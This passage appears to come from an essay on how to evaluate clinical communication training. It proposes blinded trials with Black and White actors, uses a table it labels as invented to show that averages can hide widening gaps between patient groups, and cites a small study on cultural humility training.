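Studies should mainly measure how trainees treat new patients from different groups. Trainees' confidence is a poor substitute because it can rise while their skill declines. *Addressing microaggressions in racially charged patient-provider interactions*, a 2020 pilot trial, offers a possible method. Its researchers hired Black actors for scenarios that might trigger clinicians' stereotypes, such as a man asking for pain medication after an accident at work. In a new trial, Black and White actors could present the same cases, and raters who don't know how each trainee practised could score the consultations.

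The results should show each patient group separately as well as the average. In this invented example, trainees try to recognize depression in two patient groups of equal size.

| | Patients who mention sadness | Patients who mention only bodily symptoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| After practice with a model | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| After practice with actors | 72% | 66% | 69% |

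The averages after training are almost equal, and both methods help both groups. But practice with the model widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 20, while practice with actors reduces it to 6. A school whose patients often describe distress through bodily symptoms would have good reason to prefer the actors.

Trainees' backgrounds may also matter. In *Cultural Humility Training with a Simulated Therapy Client*, Piontek (2024) interviewed seven trainees who had met a client portrayed as an African American facing discrimination. Trainees of colour concentrated more on staying focused on the client, while White trainees concentrated more on their own power and limitations. Seven people are too few to establish a general difference, but a larger trial could test for one.

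The final step would be to follow the trainees into clinics several months later. Researchers could compare the symptoms trainees record with those that patients report in a separate interview, and check whether trainees miss more symptoms in some patient groups than in others.
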